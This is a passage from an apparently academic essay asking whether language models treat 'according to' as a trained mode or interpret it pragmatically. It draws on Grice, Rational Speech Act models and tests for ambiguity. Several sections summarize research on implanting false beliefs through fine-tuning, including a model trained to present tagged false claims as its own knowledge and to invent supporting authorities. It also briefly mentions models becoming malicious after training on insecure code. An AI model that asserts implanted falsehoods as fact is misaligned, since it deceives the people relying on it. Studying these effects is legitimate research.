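This shows that a model can learn to treat an arbitrary mark as a sign of reliability, but it is weaker evidence for a distinct mode. While the model was answering a question about an alias, the researchers tried to tell from its activations which tag the alias's definition had carried. With the standard word order they did no better than guessing, so they found no sign that the tag had put the model in a lasting mode. They suggest that the model may have learned the tags as new expressions meaning something like "this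 statement is true" and "this statement is false".

The method also worked when the definitions read "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra", with a random tag in front. The same wording followed both tags, so it can't have caused the difference between them.

The tags affected how much the model learned from a statement during training, which is different from how it writes after reading one. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model used them, but the effect on later learning didn't appear. On direct questions about who an alias stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never seen before the second stage than with the reliable tag, and this remains unexplained.

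### Asking for Wikipedia by name

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, ran an early test of what source phrases do in a prompt. They hoped that naming a trusted source would make models quote what they had memorized from it and invent less. To measure quoting, they cut each answer into overlapping strings of 25 characters, about five words long, and calculated:

quoting score = strings that occur in the source / all strings in the answer

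These are some of ChatGPT's scores against Wikipedia, as percentages, on the Natural Questions dataset:

| Added after the question | Quoting score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 |
| "Based on evidence from Wikipedia:" | 32.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 |
| "Respond without using any information from Wikipedia in your response." | 32.0 |
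| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5 |

In the models they tested next, the most effective of these instructions raised the score by 5% to 105% over a plain question. Naming other sources also worked. On a set of tax cases, naming the US tax code raised ChatGPT's quoting of it from 4.4% to 13.3%. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, answers that quoted more tended to contain fewer invented claims, but more quoting didn't guarantee a correct answer.

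The third premise is therefore true, at least for instructions that name a source, but the details don't fit a trained mode well. If the effect came from familiar wording, "Based on evidence from Wikipedia" should have worked at least as well as the long instruction about attributable information, which few people would write outside a prompt. Instead, the Wikipedia phrase had no effect on this dataset, and the instruction that stated the request most fully had the largest effect. Telling the model not to use Wikipedia lowered the score slightly, so the name alone didn't trigger the effect.

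The phrase had little effect on a version of Google's T5 model without instruction tuning, but the instruction-tuned version quoted roughly twice as much with the phrase as without it. If predicting web text had tied the phrase to a mode, the effect should have been visible before instruction tuning. It seems more likely that the tuned model was following the instruction in the prompt. Developers can also train models to quote without relying on a phrase. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a method that samples several answers to a prompt, pairs answers of similar length and trains the model to prefer the answer in each pair that quotes more.

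None of this tests the second premise, that attribution phrases accompany distinctive writing. The premise is plausible for particular phrases, such as "a spokesperson said", which is typical of news reports. "According to" is much less distinctive because it appears in encyclopedias, gossip, court judgments and school essays. The phrase "according to Wikipedia" doesn't often appear in Wikipedia's own articles. People mostly write it elsewhere, when they are summarizing an article or arguing about one. A model that had only learned which words go together might therefore follow the phrase with a forum post. The model's actual quotations from Wikipedia suggest that it used what the phrase refers to.

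### Why a change in output isn't enough

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because every word in a prompt can change a model's predictions. "Bridge" makes "river" more likely, and "in 1932" makes "steel" more likely than "carbon fibre". If any change counted as a change of mode, there would be as many modes as prompts, and the hypothesis would predict nothing.

A large change in a model's output after a phrase isn't enough to show that the phrase triggers a distinct trained mode. "The opposite is true:" may reverse the rest of an answer simply because of what the words mean. The change would also have to be larger than the phrase's meaning can explain, or different in kind. The finding that models quote more from Wikipedia when a prompt names it doesn't show this, because anyone who understood the request would try to do the same.

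Appeals to authority ranked high in Du and colleagues' tests, which comes closer to supporting a distinct trained mode. But people also take a named authority as a reason for belief, so the result could come from ordinary interpretation. A better test would keep the source and the purpose the same and change only how familiar the wording is.

### A mode built on purpose

Developers can create something that fits the hypothesis much better. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat any statement inside a "facts" tag as something it already knew. They wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that took thousands of false claims for granted, put each document's claim in the tag at the start, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents.

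The model was tested with new false claims placed in the tag. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted as belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

When the original model went along with a claim in the tag, it almost always attributed the claim to the prompt. After training, the model often presented such claims as its own knowledge. In one case it invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated.

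The model's internal states also changed. Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words were prominent when it processed a false claim. In the trained model, they were about as rare for a false claim in the tag as for a true one. They were more noticeable when the same false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, so the tag made the difference.

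This is good evidence that a trained mode is possible, but not that it is all-or-nothing. The model gave up its false claims more easily under challenge than models trained on a single claim did, so its behavior still depended on the conversation. Nobody tried to turn the state on without the tag. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, though the trend held at a lower level on claims from other sources.

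The training was also far more uniform than a model's exposure to "according to" in web text. In about 94% of the main version's 526,740 examples, a document followed a filled-in tag and agreed with its contents. On the web, people use "according to" before claims they accept, doubt or want to ridicule, so training on web text does little to teach a model to treat the phrase as a signal to assert whatever comes next.

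A cue can also control one part of a model's behaviour while having little effect on another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that supported a false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each false document began with a fixed label, which the model wasn't trained to predict. The label made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, but it had little effect on whether the model believed the claim when asked a relevant question without the label.

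### Reading a warning and learning from it

If a qualification put a model into a separate mode, what the model learned under that qualification might stay there. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested a strong kind of qualification by fine-tuning a model on documents that flagged their claims as false. "Belief" here means answering as if a claim were true:

| Training | Average belief in the false claims |
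|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents that flag the claims as false | 88.6% |
| The same kind of documents without the flags | 92.4% |

Training raised belief by 89.9 percentage points without flags and by 86.1 with them, so the flags prevented only about 4% of the increase. Yet when the model read the documents in its prompt, it recognized that the claims were false. Slocum and colleagues had similarly reported that disclaimers on training documents barely reduced belief in plausible claims, although the model could spot the disclaimers when asked.

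A model uses a qualification differently when it appears in a prompt than when it appears in training data. Suppose a document says "The following claim is false" and then "The bridge opened in 1932." A model with this document in its prompt can use the warning and the date together to answer a question.

In training, the model must predict each token, including "1932". It can do this by learning that a date like this follows a warning like this, or by learning to connect the bridge with 1932. Both improve the prediction, and the connection also works in every document that words its warning differently. When a user later asks about the bridge, the prompt contains no warning, so the connection shapes the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the belief scores alone don't prove it.

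The result counts against the idea that a verbal qualification automatically keeps a model from believing the text that follows. If it did so completely, belief would have stayed near 2.5% when the flags were absent. The result is still compatible with a weaker hypothesis, that a phrase controls how the model writes while the phrase is present but not what it learns from the text.

The training also affects how much of what a model learns depends on a cue. Sutradhar and Roger compared three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the model. At the lowest rate, the model treated the claims as true only when they were in the tag. At twice that rate, it began to treat them as true without the tag as well.

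Denying a claim differs from attributing it to a bad source, as in "According to a paper known for its hoaxes, the bridge opened in 1932." The closest comparison for such an attribution is the random tags, which slightly reduced learning from an unreliable source, but only after the model had trained on questions that showed the source was unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried skipping that first stage and using "is" and "isn't" as the tags. The model learned more from the "is" statements when they asked it directly who an alias stood for, but not when they asked about the person's life.

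### Personas as a weaker version

Some researchers think that context changes which kind of writer or character a model imitates. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model that learns to predict text also learns to simulate personas, the people and characters who produce it. Later training selects and refines one persona, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

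Applying this to attribution gives a weaker version of the trained-mode hypothesis. A phrase like "according to the city archive" would be evidence about who is writing, and the model would shift towards how such a writer would continue, without needing a separate mechanism for the phrase.

In an invented example, a model expects 20% of texts about bridges to be encyclopedia entries and 80% to be forum posts. The phrase occurs in 6% of the entries and 1% of the posts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an encyclopedia entry after the phrase is:

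(0.2 × 0.06) / (0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.6

If the writer then adds "lol", which occurs in 0.1% of the entries and 5% of the posts, the probability falls to about 3%. The phrase does affect the probability, but only by degree, and other clues can cancel its effect. A rare paraphrase would work too, as long as the same kind of writer would use it.

Several findings that Marks and colleagues review are consistent with this account. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that became more active after training on bad behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. The model was using some of the same internal machinery for its own conduct and for the speech of others. In another study, emotional conversations made models drift from their usual Assistant character, which suggests a gradual change more than a switch.

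The persona account also helps explain why a qualification sometimes survives training. Models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations, but this mostly doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request isn't a sign of bad character. The warnings in *Negation Neglect*, by contrast, had to stop the model from learning a claim, and a sincere writer and a careful debunker would both have mentioned the bridge and 1932 together.

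Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour personas explain. They also consider a "router" view, in which later training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. A router that responded to the words "according to", no matter who was speaking, would be close to a trained mode, but none of the evidence they review concerns attribution phrases.

Fiction would offer a way to test whether a phrase like "according to" triggers a distinct mode or is only a clue about the writer. Suppose a model is continuing a story in which a pirate says, "According to the harbour archive, the bridge". If the phrase is only a clue, the rest of the story should outweigh it and the pirate should keep talking like a pirate. If the model regularly switched to the prose of a reference book, and did so less often after an equally clear paraphrase, that would be evidence for a mode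 tied to the phrase itself.

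## The case for ordinary pragmatic inference

People often learn more from "According to the city's website, the bridge opened in 1932" than the sentence states, because they consider why the speaker mentioned the website. The pragmatic-inference hypothesis is that language models handle attribution phrases in much the same way. On this view, "according to" has one meaning, and a model combines it with the context to infer what the writer is conveying. The phrase can therefore change the model's output even if training hasn't given the model a special mode for it.

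### What a speaker implies by naming a source

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained such inferences by assuming that speakers normally cooperate. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and listeners have similar expectations of what people say. Grice sorted these expectations into four kinds of maxim:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
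- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

When a speaker seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an explanation in which the speaker is still cooperating. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison would be irrelevant unless the speaker meant something by it, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way a conversational implicature.

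Sometimes a speaker can't satisfy two maxims at once. Lecture notes by Cohen (2008) include Grice's example of a person who says that a friend lives "somewhere in the south of France" when the listener needs to know the town. The speaker would have to name the town to satisfy the maxim of Quantity, but guessing would violate the maxim of Quality. The listener can therefore infer that the speaker doesn't know which town it is.

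Naming a source can have the same effect. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and a guide replies, "According to the city's website, it opened in 1932." The shorter reply "It opened in 1932" would have answered the question. A listener who assumes she is cooperating may therefore conclude that she lacked the evidence to vouch for the date herself.

To infer from this that the guide thinks the date is wrong, the listener would also need a reason to believe that she has looked into it. If she has written a history of the bridge, she presumably has her own view of the date, and attributing the date to the website suggests that she disagrees with it.

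The guide can cancel the implicature without contradicting herself: "According to the city's website, it opened in 1932, and I've seen the records, so I'm sure that's right." By contrast, "Maria knows that it opened in 1932, but it didn't" is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a similar case, in which a speaker says something looks red to them. Listeners may suspect that the speaker has some doubt about the colour, but the speaker can add that they didn't mean to suggest any.

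The implicature also depends on the question. If a colleague asks the guide what date the website gives, "It opened in 1932" wouldn't be a better answer, because it doesn't mention the website. Attributing the date to the website therefore doesn't show whether the guide accepts it.

### A worked model

The Rational Speech Act framework models Grice's account using probabilities. As *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) describes it, the standard model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who considers only what a sentence literally means. A speaker tends to choose sentences that would inform this listener well, and a pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the speaker's situation from the sentence.

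In this example, someone has asked when the bridge opened. The listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker vouches for the date and that she has only the website's report:

| Speaker's situation | "It opened in 1932" | "According to the website, it opened in 1932" |
|---|---|---|
| Vouches for the date | Can use | Can use |
| Has only the report | Can't use | Can use |

The table shows what the speaker is entitled to say, whereas the standard model uses only what is true. Truth wouldn't distinguish the two situations, because the date may be right even if the speaker has only the report. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) makes the same change in a study of Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Its model limits the speaker to sentences that the norms of her speech act allow. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*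 (2021) also describes models in which listeners infer what a speaker knows, and connects them with Grice's maxim that speakers should have adequate evidence for what they say.

The calculation has three steps.

1. *The literal listener.* After the plain statement, the literal listener is certain that the speaker vouches for the date. After the attribution, which fits both situations, the probability stays at 1/2.

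2. *The speaker.* If sentences have no cost, the speaker chooses each one with a probability proportional to:

   (literal listener's probability for the speaker's real situation)^α

The number α, called rationality, sets how reliably a speaker picks the most informative sentence. With α = 1, a speaker who vouches for the date gives the plain statement a weight of 1 and the attribution a weight of 1/2, so she chooses the plain statement two times in three. A speaker who has only the report always uses the attribution.

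3. *The pragmatic listener.* After hearing the attribution, the pragmatic listener calculates the probability that the speaker vouches for the date:

   (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4

The attribution lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/4. A more consistent speaker would lower it further. With α = 4, she would attribute only one in 17 of the dates she vouches for, and the probability would fall to 1/18. Penalizing the longer sentence would also lower it.

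If the question was "What does the website say?", the plain statement is no longer an alternative. Both kinds of speaker use the attribution every time, so the probability stays at 1/2. The same would happen if a developer made a chatbot attribute every claim to a source. Readers who knew about this rule couldn't use "according to" to judge how well supported a claim was, and others might mistake the phrase for a sign of doubt.

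The result also depends on what the listener expected beforehand. With α = 1 and no costs, the new probability is the square of the old one. A listener who expects most people to accept what the city archive says might start at 80% and end at 64%. A listener who starts at 20%, because few people would vouch for a story from the pub, ends at 4%.

Doubting that the speaker vouches for a date isn't the same as doubting the date. Suppose that dates people vouch for are right 95% of the time, that the archive's reports are right 90% of the time, and that the man in the pub is right 50% of the time. If the probability of vouching is 1/4 in both cases, the listener should believe the date as follows:

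archive: 1/4 × 0.95 + 3/4 × 0.90 = 0.91

man in the pub: 1/4 × 0.95 + 3/4 × 0.50 = 0.61

Compared with a plain statement, naming the archive as the source lowers belief by about 4 percentage points, and naming the man in the pub lowers it by about 34. The same meaning of "according to" can therefore lower belief very little or a great deal.

A speaker's choice of source can be informative. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models listeners who consider what a speaker, such as a prosecutor, would have said in other circumstances. A prosecutor with strong evidence would have presented it, so a weak argument can make a juror less confident that the defendant is guilty. Likewise, if someone trying hard to convince you that the bridge opened in 1932 cites only a man in the pub, they probably have no better source.

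### Why one meaning may be enough

Grice used implicature to argue against giving words extra meanings. "Some of the arches are stone" usually suggests that not all of them are. The listener can infer this from the fact that the speaker didn't say "all", so "some" doesn't need a second meaning of "some but not all". The speaker can also cancel the suggestion by adding "in fact, all of them are."

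In *Further notes on logic and conversation* (1978), Grice asks how to tell whether a word has several senses or one sense with several implicatures. Turner, in *POSSIBLE (How to read Grice)*, quotes Grice's rule as "don't multiply senses beyond necessity". Saul Kripke later turned a similar idea into a test by asking whether a word with only the simpler meaning would still produce the effect.

The dispute over whether the Turkish ending *-DI* marks direct evidence or only the past depends on the same choice. As Karakaş and Şimşek describe the second view, listeners infer from context that the speaker has direct evidence, so the ending doesn't need to mark it.

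The parsimony argument about language models has the same form:

1. To predict text well, a model needs to represent what attribution phrases mean and to use context in interpreting them.
2. These two abilities can account for the effects that researchers have observed.
3. A trained mode would add a mechanism without explaining anything more.
4. We should therefore not assume that there is one.

The second premise is the one to dispute, because a familiar phrase might have a larger effect than an equally clear paraphrase. If meaning and context couldn't explain that difference, another mechanism would be necessary, and Grice's rule would allow it.

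The rule also may not carry over to neural networks. An extra sense is one more thing every speaker has to learn, but a network with billions of adjustable numbers can store many special cases, and its training favours whatever improves its predictions, however untidy. People take shortcuts too. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but nobody has to reason their way to the request. A model trained on millions of uses of "according to" could have a similar shortcut, even if it could also work out what the phrase conveys. The parsimony argument is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence of a trained mode before believing in one, but it can't rule one out.

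### What pragmatic inference predicts

If models interpret attributions by pragmatic inference, an attribution's effect should depend on how reliable the source is. In an example from *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024), someone who hears from a reliable source that Ariadne has read *War and Peace* will pass it on as true, but they should be reluctant to commit to the claim if it comes from a pathological liar.

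People do adjust for unreliable sources. Jhang cites a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss in which people discounted information from untrustworthy sources when they received it, though the discount faded with time. Something somewhat similar happened to models fine-tuned on claims flagged as false. They recognized the warnings while reading but later answered as if the claims were true, and this later failure doesn't show that they made no inference while reading.

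The evidence from models is mixed. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models deferred more readily to an answer labelled as a human expert's. But other tests found that models were poor at telling reliable sources from merely popular ones, which is harder than responding to the word "expert".

The effect should also be possible to cancel. Researchers could compare these two prompts:

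- "The bridge opened in 1932. The city's records confirm this."
- "According to a man in the pub, the bridge opened in 1932. The city's records confirm this."

On the pragmatic account, a model should believe the date almost equally with or without "according to", because the records make the man's reliability nearly irrelevant. If the phrase triggered a fixed response, some of its effect should remain. Both prompts have to include the records' confirmation because it would raise belief by itself.

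Finally, the effect should carry over to new wordings and other languages. The inconsistent results Karakaş and Şimşek found in Turkish don't settle this, because they concern how models choose verb endings, not how they interpret them. Some models hardly varied their choice. When the prompt simply asked for the missing word, two of the ten used *-DI* in every answer the researchers could classify.

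Even success in Turkish wouldn't rule out trained modes, because a model could have learned a separate mode from Turkish text. An invented verb ending would be a better test. A prompt could explain that speakers of a made-up language add "-vu" to a verb when they are only repeating what someone told them. If the model then gave less weight to claims with "-vu", it would be using the explanation, since earlier training couldn't have tied the ending to a mode.

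### How well models draw pragmatic inferences

The hypothesis would be hard to believe if models couldn't draw pragmatic inferences at all. Pan and Kehler, in *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?* (2025), tested models on an inference that readers can easily miss. "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" suggests that she detests them because of those traits, while "Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla" doesn't suggest that she detests them because of where they live. Readers don't need to infer a reason, because both sentences make sense without one.

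Pan and Kehler asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o whether each sentence explained Melissa's attitude. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered yes almost only for sentences that did, while GPT-3.5 often answered yes when no explanation was intended. For smaller open models, the researchers measured the probability of the continuation "and I don't know why", which fits badly if the sentence has already suggested a reason. All four Llama 3.2 models gave it a lower probability after "detests the children who are arrogant and rude" than after the sentence about La Jolla. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, showed no sign of the inference.

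Two of the Llama models had no instruction tuning, so predicting text was enough for them to learn this inference. That supports the first premise of the parsimony argument. But inferring why Melissa detests some children doesn't require judging whether the speaker vouches for a claim.

Models have had more trouble with other inferences. Pan and Kehler cite a 2022 study in which an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 missed implicatures like the one from "some" to "not all". In a 2023 study they review, larger models did well with indirect requests, metaphor and irony, and models' wrong answers tended to be the literal meaning. Jhang cites 2024 work closer to attribution, in which verbs like "say" and adverbs that mark the source of information disrupted models' judgments of what follows from a sentence.

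A model can also fail to act on an inference that its activations seem to contain. Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026) studied messages in which people shared something they had made. Each of 60 objects appeared in two messages with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Before that ending, the sender said in one message that they were proud of the object and wanted recognition, and in the other asked for blunt criticism.

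A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, identified what the sender wanted every time, even on phrasings that weren't in its training data. A classifier based only on which words appeared did no better than guessing. Yet when senders wanted recognition, the model gave it without unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Adding a related direction to the model's activations raised this to 98%.

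Kwon found the same information in all six models tested, but only three clearly failed to act on it. Those three respected the wish for recognition 57% to 65% of the time, and the others 82% to 93%. In another test, the senders only implied what they wanted, for example by saying that the object was a present for their mother (appreciation) or was going in a portfolio (criticism). Probes still identified the intent 87% to 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of inference, because the intent could be identified from the words alone with 65% accuracy.

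These results concern what users want, not whether they vouch for a claim, but they suggest that a wrong answer doesn't prove a model missed the implication. Something similar may have happened when models confused a user's report with the truth of the claim, since telling them not to fact-check restored much of their accuracy. In Kwon's experiment, a strong habit of offering feedback could have overridden the inference.

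But as in the studies of confidence, probes and steering don't show that the model normally uses this information. The direction that changed the model's replies came from a later layer than the one where the probe worked best, and at full strength it could override an explicit request for feedback.

The pragmatic hypothesis can become impossible to refute if researchers count every success as inference and every failure as an inference that the model didn't use. They need to say in advance what a model should do with an attribution, and accept failure as evidence that pragmatic inference isn't controlling the answer. Uneven results don't favour a trained mode either, because a mode tied to a phrase should have much the same effect whenever the phrase appears.

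### Whether a chatbot can imply anything

On Grice's definition, a speaker who implicates something must think that the listener can work it out. If chatbots have no thoughts or intentions, it seems they can't implicate anything. Hedges raise a similar problem, because "probably" weakens a speaker's commitment and a chatbot may have no commitment to weaken. The objection applies when a chatbot produces the hedge or attribution itself, but not when a model interprets text written by people, because those people had the intentions.

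The most radical version comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They begin with ambiguous sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window." If Sita says this, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, even if her listeners have good reason to take it the other way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot has no such intention, so nothing determines what its sentence means. They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else and speakers' intentions determine which convention applies.

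In one of their examples, Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her attribution takes its meaning from the original speaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject such borrowing as a general solution for chatbots. They think there are few cases where a chatbot might seem to borrow meaning this way, such as when it repeats a website. They still accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from chatbots' outputs.

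Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, ask for less than this. They argue that for something to be capable of assertion, its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. One fine-tuned to be correct or to stick to its sources may meet it, but still fails the second.

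According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), sanctioning on this account requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism but has nothing to lose, so it makes no assertions. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, and conclude that chatbots don't have interests that a sanction could harm.

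Schlangen (2025) argues in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* that a person who asserts something gives listeners a right to rely on it, because the person can suffer if it proves unfounded. Chatbots can't suffer in this way, so they produce only "loose talk", which may change what readers believe without entitling them to believe it. Schlangen argues that adding attributions doesn't help, because the chatbot's claim about its source is as unreliable as the claim it is supposed to support. That is a fair criticism of "according to the city's website" without a link. But if the chatbot provides a link, readers can open it and rely on the website instead.

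Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots make assertions leaves too much unexplained. Chatbots defend their claims, give reasons and retract mistakes, as asserters do. People who worry about chatbots presenting falsehoods as facts also assume that some outputs, unlike a short story written on request, present things as facts. Williams and Bayne therefore propose a category of proto-assertion, based on how children develop the ability to assert, and treat chatbots as borderline cases. This fits hedging well, since commitment could also come in degrees. But the proposal doesn't specify how much a reader may rely on a proto-assertion, or how much less they may rely on one hedged with "probably".

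They also consider whether a chatbot speaks for someone else, like a child passing on her father's request for flour at a shop. In a typical chatbot conversation, however, it is less obvious whom the chatbot would be speaking for. The company that built it may never have considered when the bridge opened.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that the outputs are literally meaningless but compares them to props in a game of make-believe. An actor can use a banana as a dagger whatever the farmer intended, and readers can likewise treat a chatbot's text as the words of an imaginary speaker. They can still learn about the real world this way, just as imagining Italy as a boot helps people find a town on its arch. This idea could be extended to implicature. If the imaginary speaker says "according to the website", the reader can ask why the speaker didn't simply give the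 date.

On all these views, readers can still draw the inference whatever the chatbot intends. The last step of the worked model uses only the probability of each phrase in each situation, not the chatbot's intentions. Suppose a chatbot states well-supported dates plainly two-thirds of the time and attributes the rest to a source, but always attributes dates for which it has only a report. If the two kinds of date are equally common, a reader who sees "according to" should conclude that the probability of good support is 1/4.

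But the reply doesn't explain why a chatbot should choose its phrases in that pattern. Grice thought people had a reason to follow the maxims, because anyone who wants to exchange information benefits from doing so. A chatbot's pattern comes from its training, and a new version may have a different one. Readers who interpret the chatbot as they would a person may then draw the wrong conclusion without noticing. The reply also doesn't settle who is to blame. A guide who knows the website is wrong and repeats its date has misled her listener, but if a chatbot's wording creates the same false impression, it is unclear whether anyone has misled the reader.

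The reply also doesn't show that the chatbot itself reasons pragmatically. A trained tendency to write "according to" whenever support is weak could produce exactly the same frequencies, and readers would be just as justified in drawing the inference.

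## Philosophers' tests for ambiguity

A speaker can use "according to the almanac" just to report a forecast, or to present it as worth believing. Either the phrase has two meanings, or it has one and listeners infer which use the speaker intends. Philosophers and linguists have faced the same question about many other expressions and have developed tests to help answer it.

### Two meanings, or one with several uses

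"Bank" has two unrelated meanings, the edge of a river and a financial institution. A polysemous word has related meanings, such as "lamb", which can mean the animal or its meat. In *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, Liebesman and Magidor (2022) count polysemy as a common type of ambiguity, though some writers distinguish polysemy from ambiguity.

Other words have one meaning that leaves something open. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" may be about an older or a younger sister, but that doesn't give "sister" two meanings. Zwicky and Sadock use this example in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975) and call this kind of openness lack of specification. Linguists also call it vagueness, but philosophers usually use that word for unclear boundaries, such as how little hair makes someone bald.

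A word with one meaning can also convey something extra in context, as "some" often conveys "not all". In *Polysemy and Philosophy*, Michelle Liu (2025) gives the example of calling an agile friend a gibbon. The listener understands, but "gibbon" doesn't gain a new sense that covers people, though it might if enough speakers used it that way. Some linguists think polysemy often begins like this, so improvised and established meanings may differ only in degree. This makes it harder to tell whether a phrase as common as "according to" has a second meaning or only conveys something extra in context.

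### How meanings relate to modes

If an attribution phrase had two stored meanings, it would be the linguistic counterpart of a language model with two modes, whereas a single meaning supplemented by inference would correspond to the pragmatic account.

The analogy is loose because a mode is a way of producing text, not a meaning. "Once upon a time" has only one meaning, but it could still switch a model into storytelling. A model could also handle both meanings of "bank" without switching modes, using the same machinery it uses for every other word.

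The tests also rely on speakers' judgments of whether sentences sound right, which are evidence about English but only indirect evidence about how people store word meanings. Psycholinguists study storage by measuring how people process words. In research reviewed by Michelle Liu, unrelated meanings of a word interfere with each other, while related senses often make each other easier to process, as if they shared one entry in a mental dictionary. Distantly related senses behave more like unrelated meanings. On one theory, the shared entry contains only the most common sense and people routinely infer the others, so even a clearly polysemous word may not have two stored meanings.

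The tests can still help establish whether "according to" has two meanings in English for a model to learn. If it doesn't, a separate mode for the phrase would have to come from something else in training.

### The contradiction test

When one supposed meaning of a word is narrower than the other, the test for ambiguity is whether a speaker can deny the narrow one while accepting the broad one. "Dog" can mean any canine or, among breeders, only a male one. Zwicky and Sadock point out that someone can therefore say "That isn't a dog; it's a bitch" without contradiction, because the speaker denies only that the animal is male. "That isn't a lion; it's a lioness" sounds wrong because "lion" has no separate sense that excludes females.

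"According to" has two candidate meanings of this kind:

- *Reporting:* the source says so.
- *Vouching:* the source says so, and it can be trusted on this.

"According to the almanac, it will rain, but it won't" is not a contradiction, which is strong evidence that "according to" has the reporting meaning. "As the almanac says, it will rain, but it won't" does sound contradictory, because "as the almanac says" commits the speaker to the claim that it will rain.

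But the sentence doesn't rule out a vouching meaning as well. If the phrase had both meanings, listeners would choose the one that made sense, just as they understand "That dog is a female" even though "dog" can also mean a male dog.

We can test whether "according to" has a vouching meaning by trying to deny that meaning. Suppose the almanac predicts rain, and everyone knows that it is wrong. If someone asks, "According to the almanac, will it rain?", the natural answer is "Yes, but it's wrong." Answering "No, the almanac says it will, but it's wrong" sounds confused. If "according to the almanac" could also mean that the almanac can be trusted, "no" should be a reasonable answer on that meaning. This counts against a vouching meaning, but only moderately, because a question about what an almanac predicts already favours the reporting meaning.

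### Making one word do two jobs

Identity tests use sentences in which two clauses have to share a meaning. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that he gobbled it or that he threw it on the ground. In "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches", either both men gobbled their lunches or both threw them on the ground. Zwicky and Sadock conclude that "tossed down" is ambiguous, since a phrase with a single, unspecific meaning would let each man do something different. "Anna has a sister, and so does Ben" allows such a difference, since Anna's sister can be older than her and Ben's younger than him.

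A sentence that uses one word in two senses at once often sounds odd, an effect called zeugma. "He opened the door and his heart" sounds like a joke because "opened" has to be literal for the door and figurative for the heart. Liebesman and Magidor give the example "The ball is spherical and took place at noon." Pronouns can produce the same effect, as in "The hikers were resting along the bank when it collected the debt."

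"According to the almanac and my horoscope, it will rain" isn't zeugmatic, even if the speaker trusts the almanac and thinks horoscopes are nonsense. One might conclude that "according to" has a single meaning, because otherwise the speaker would have to be using it in two senses at once, to endorse the almanac and only to report the horoscope.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the vouching meaning includes the reporting one. If the almanac says it will rain and can be trusted, then it says it will rain. The speaker can use the reporting meaning for both sources and still tell the truth, so the sentence would sound fine even if the phrase also had a vouching meaning.

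Zwicky and Sadock describe this problem in general. One of their examples is an attribution, "The police reported that the culprit had fled", which can suggest that the culprit really had fled or leave the matter open. Zwicky and Sadock conclude that identity tests can neither support nor refute an ambiguity here, because any situation that fits the stronger understanding also fits the weaker one. The sentence about the almanac and the horoscope therefore shows that the reporting meaning is enough there, but gives almost no evidence against a second meaning.

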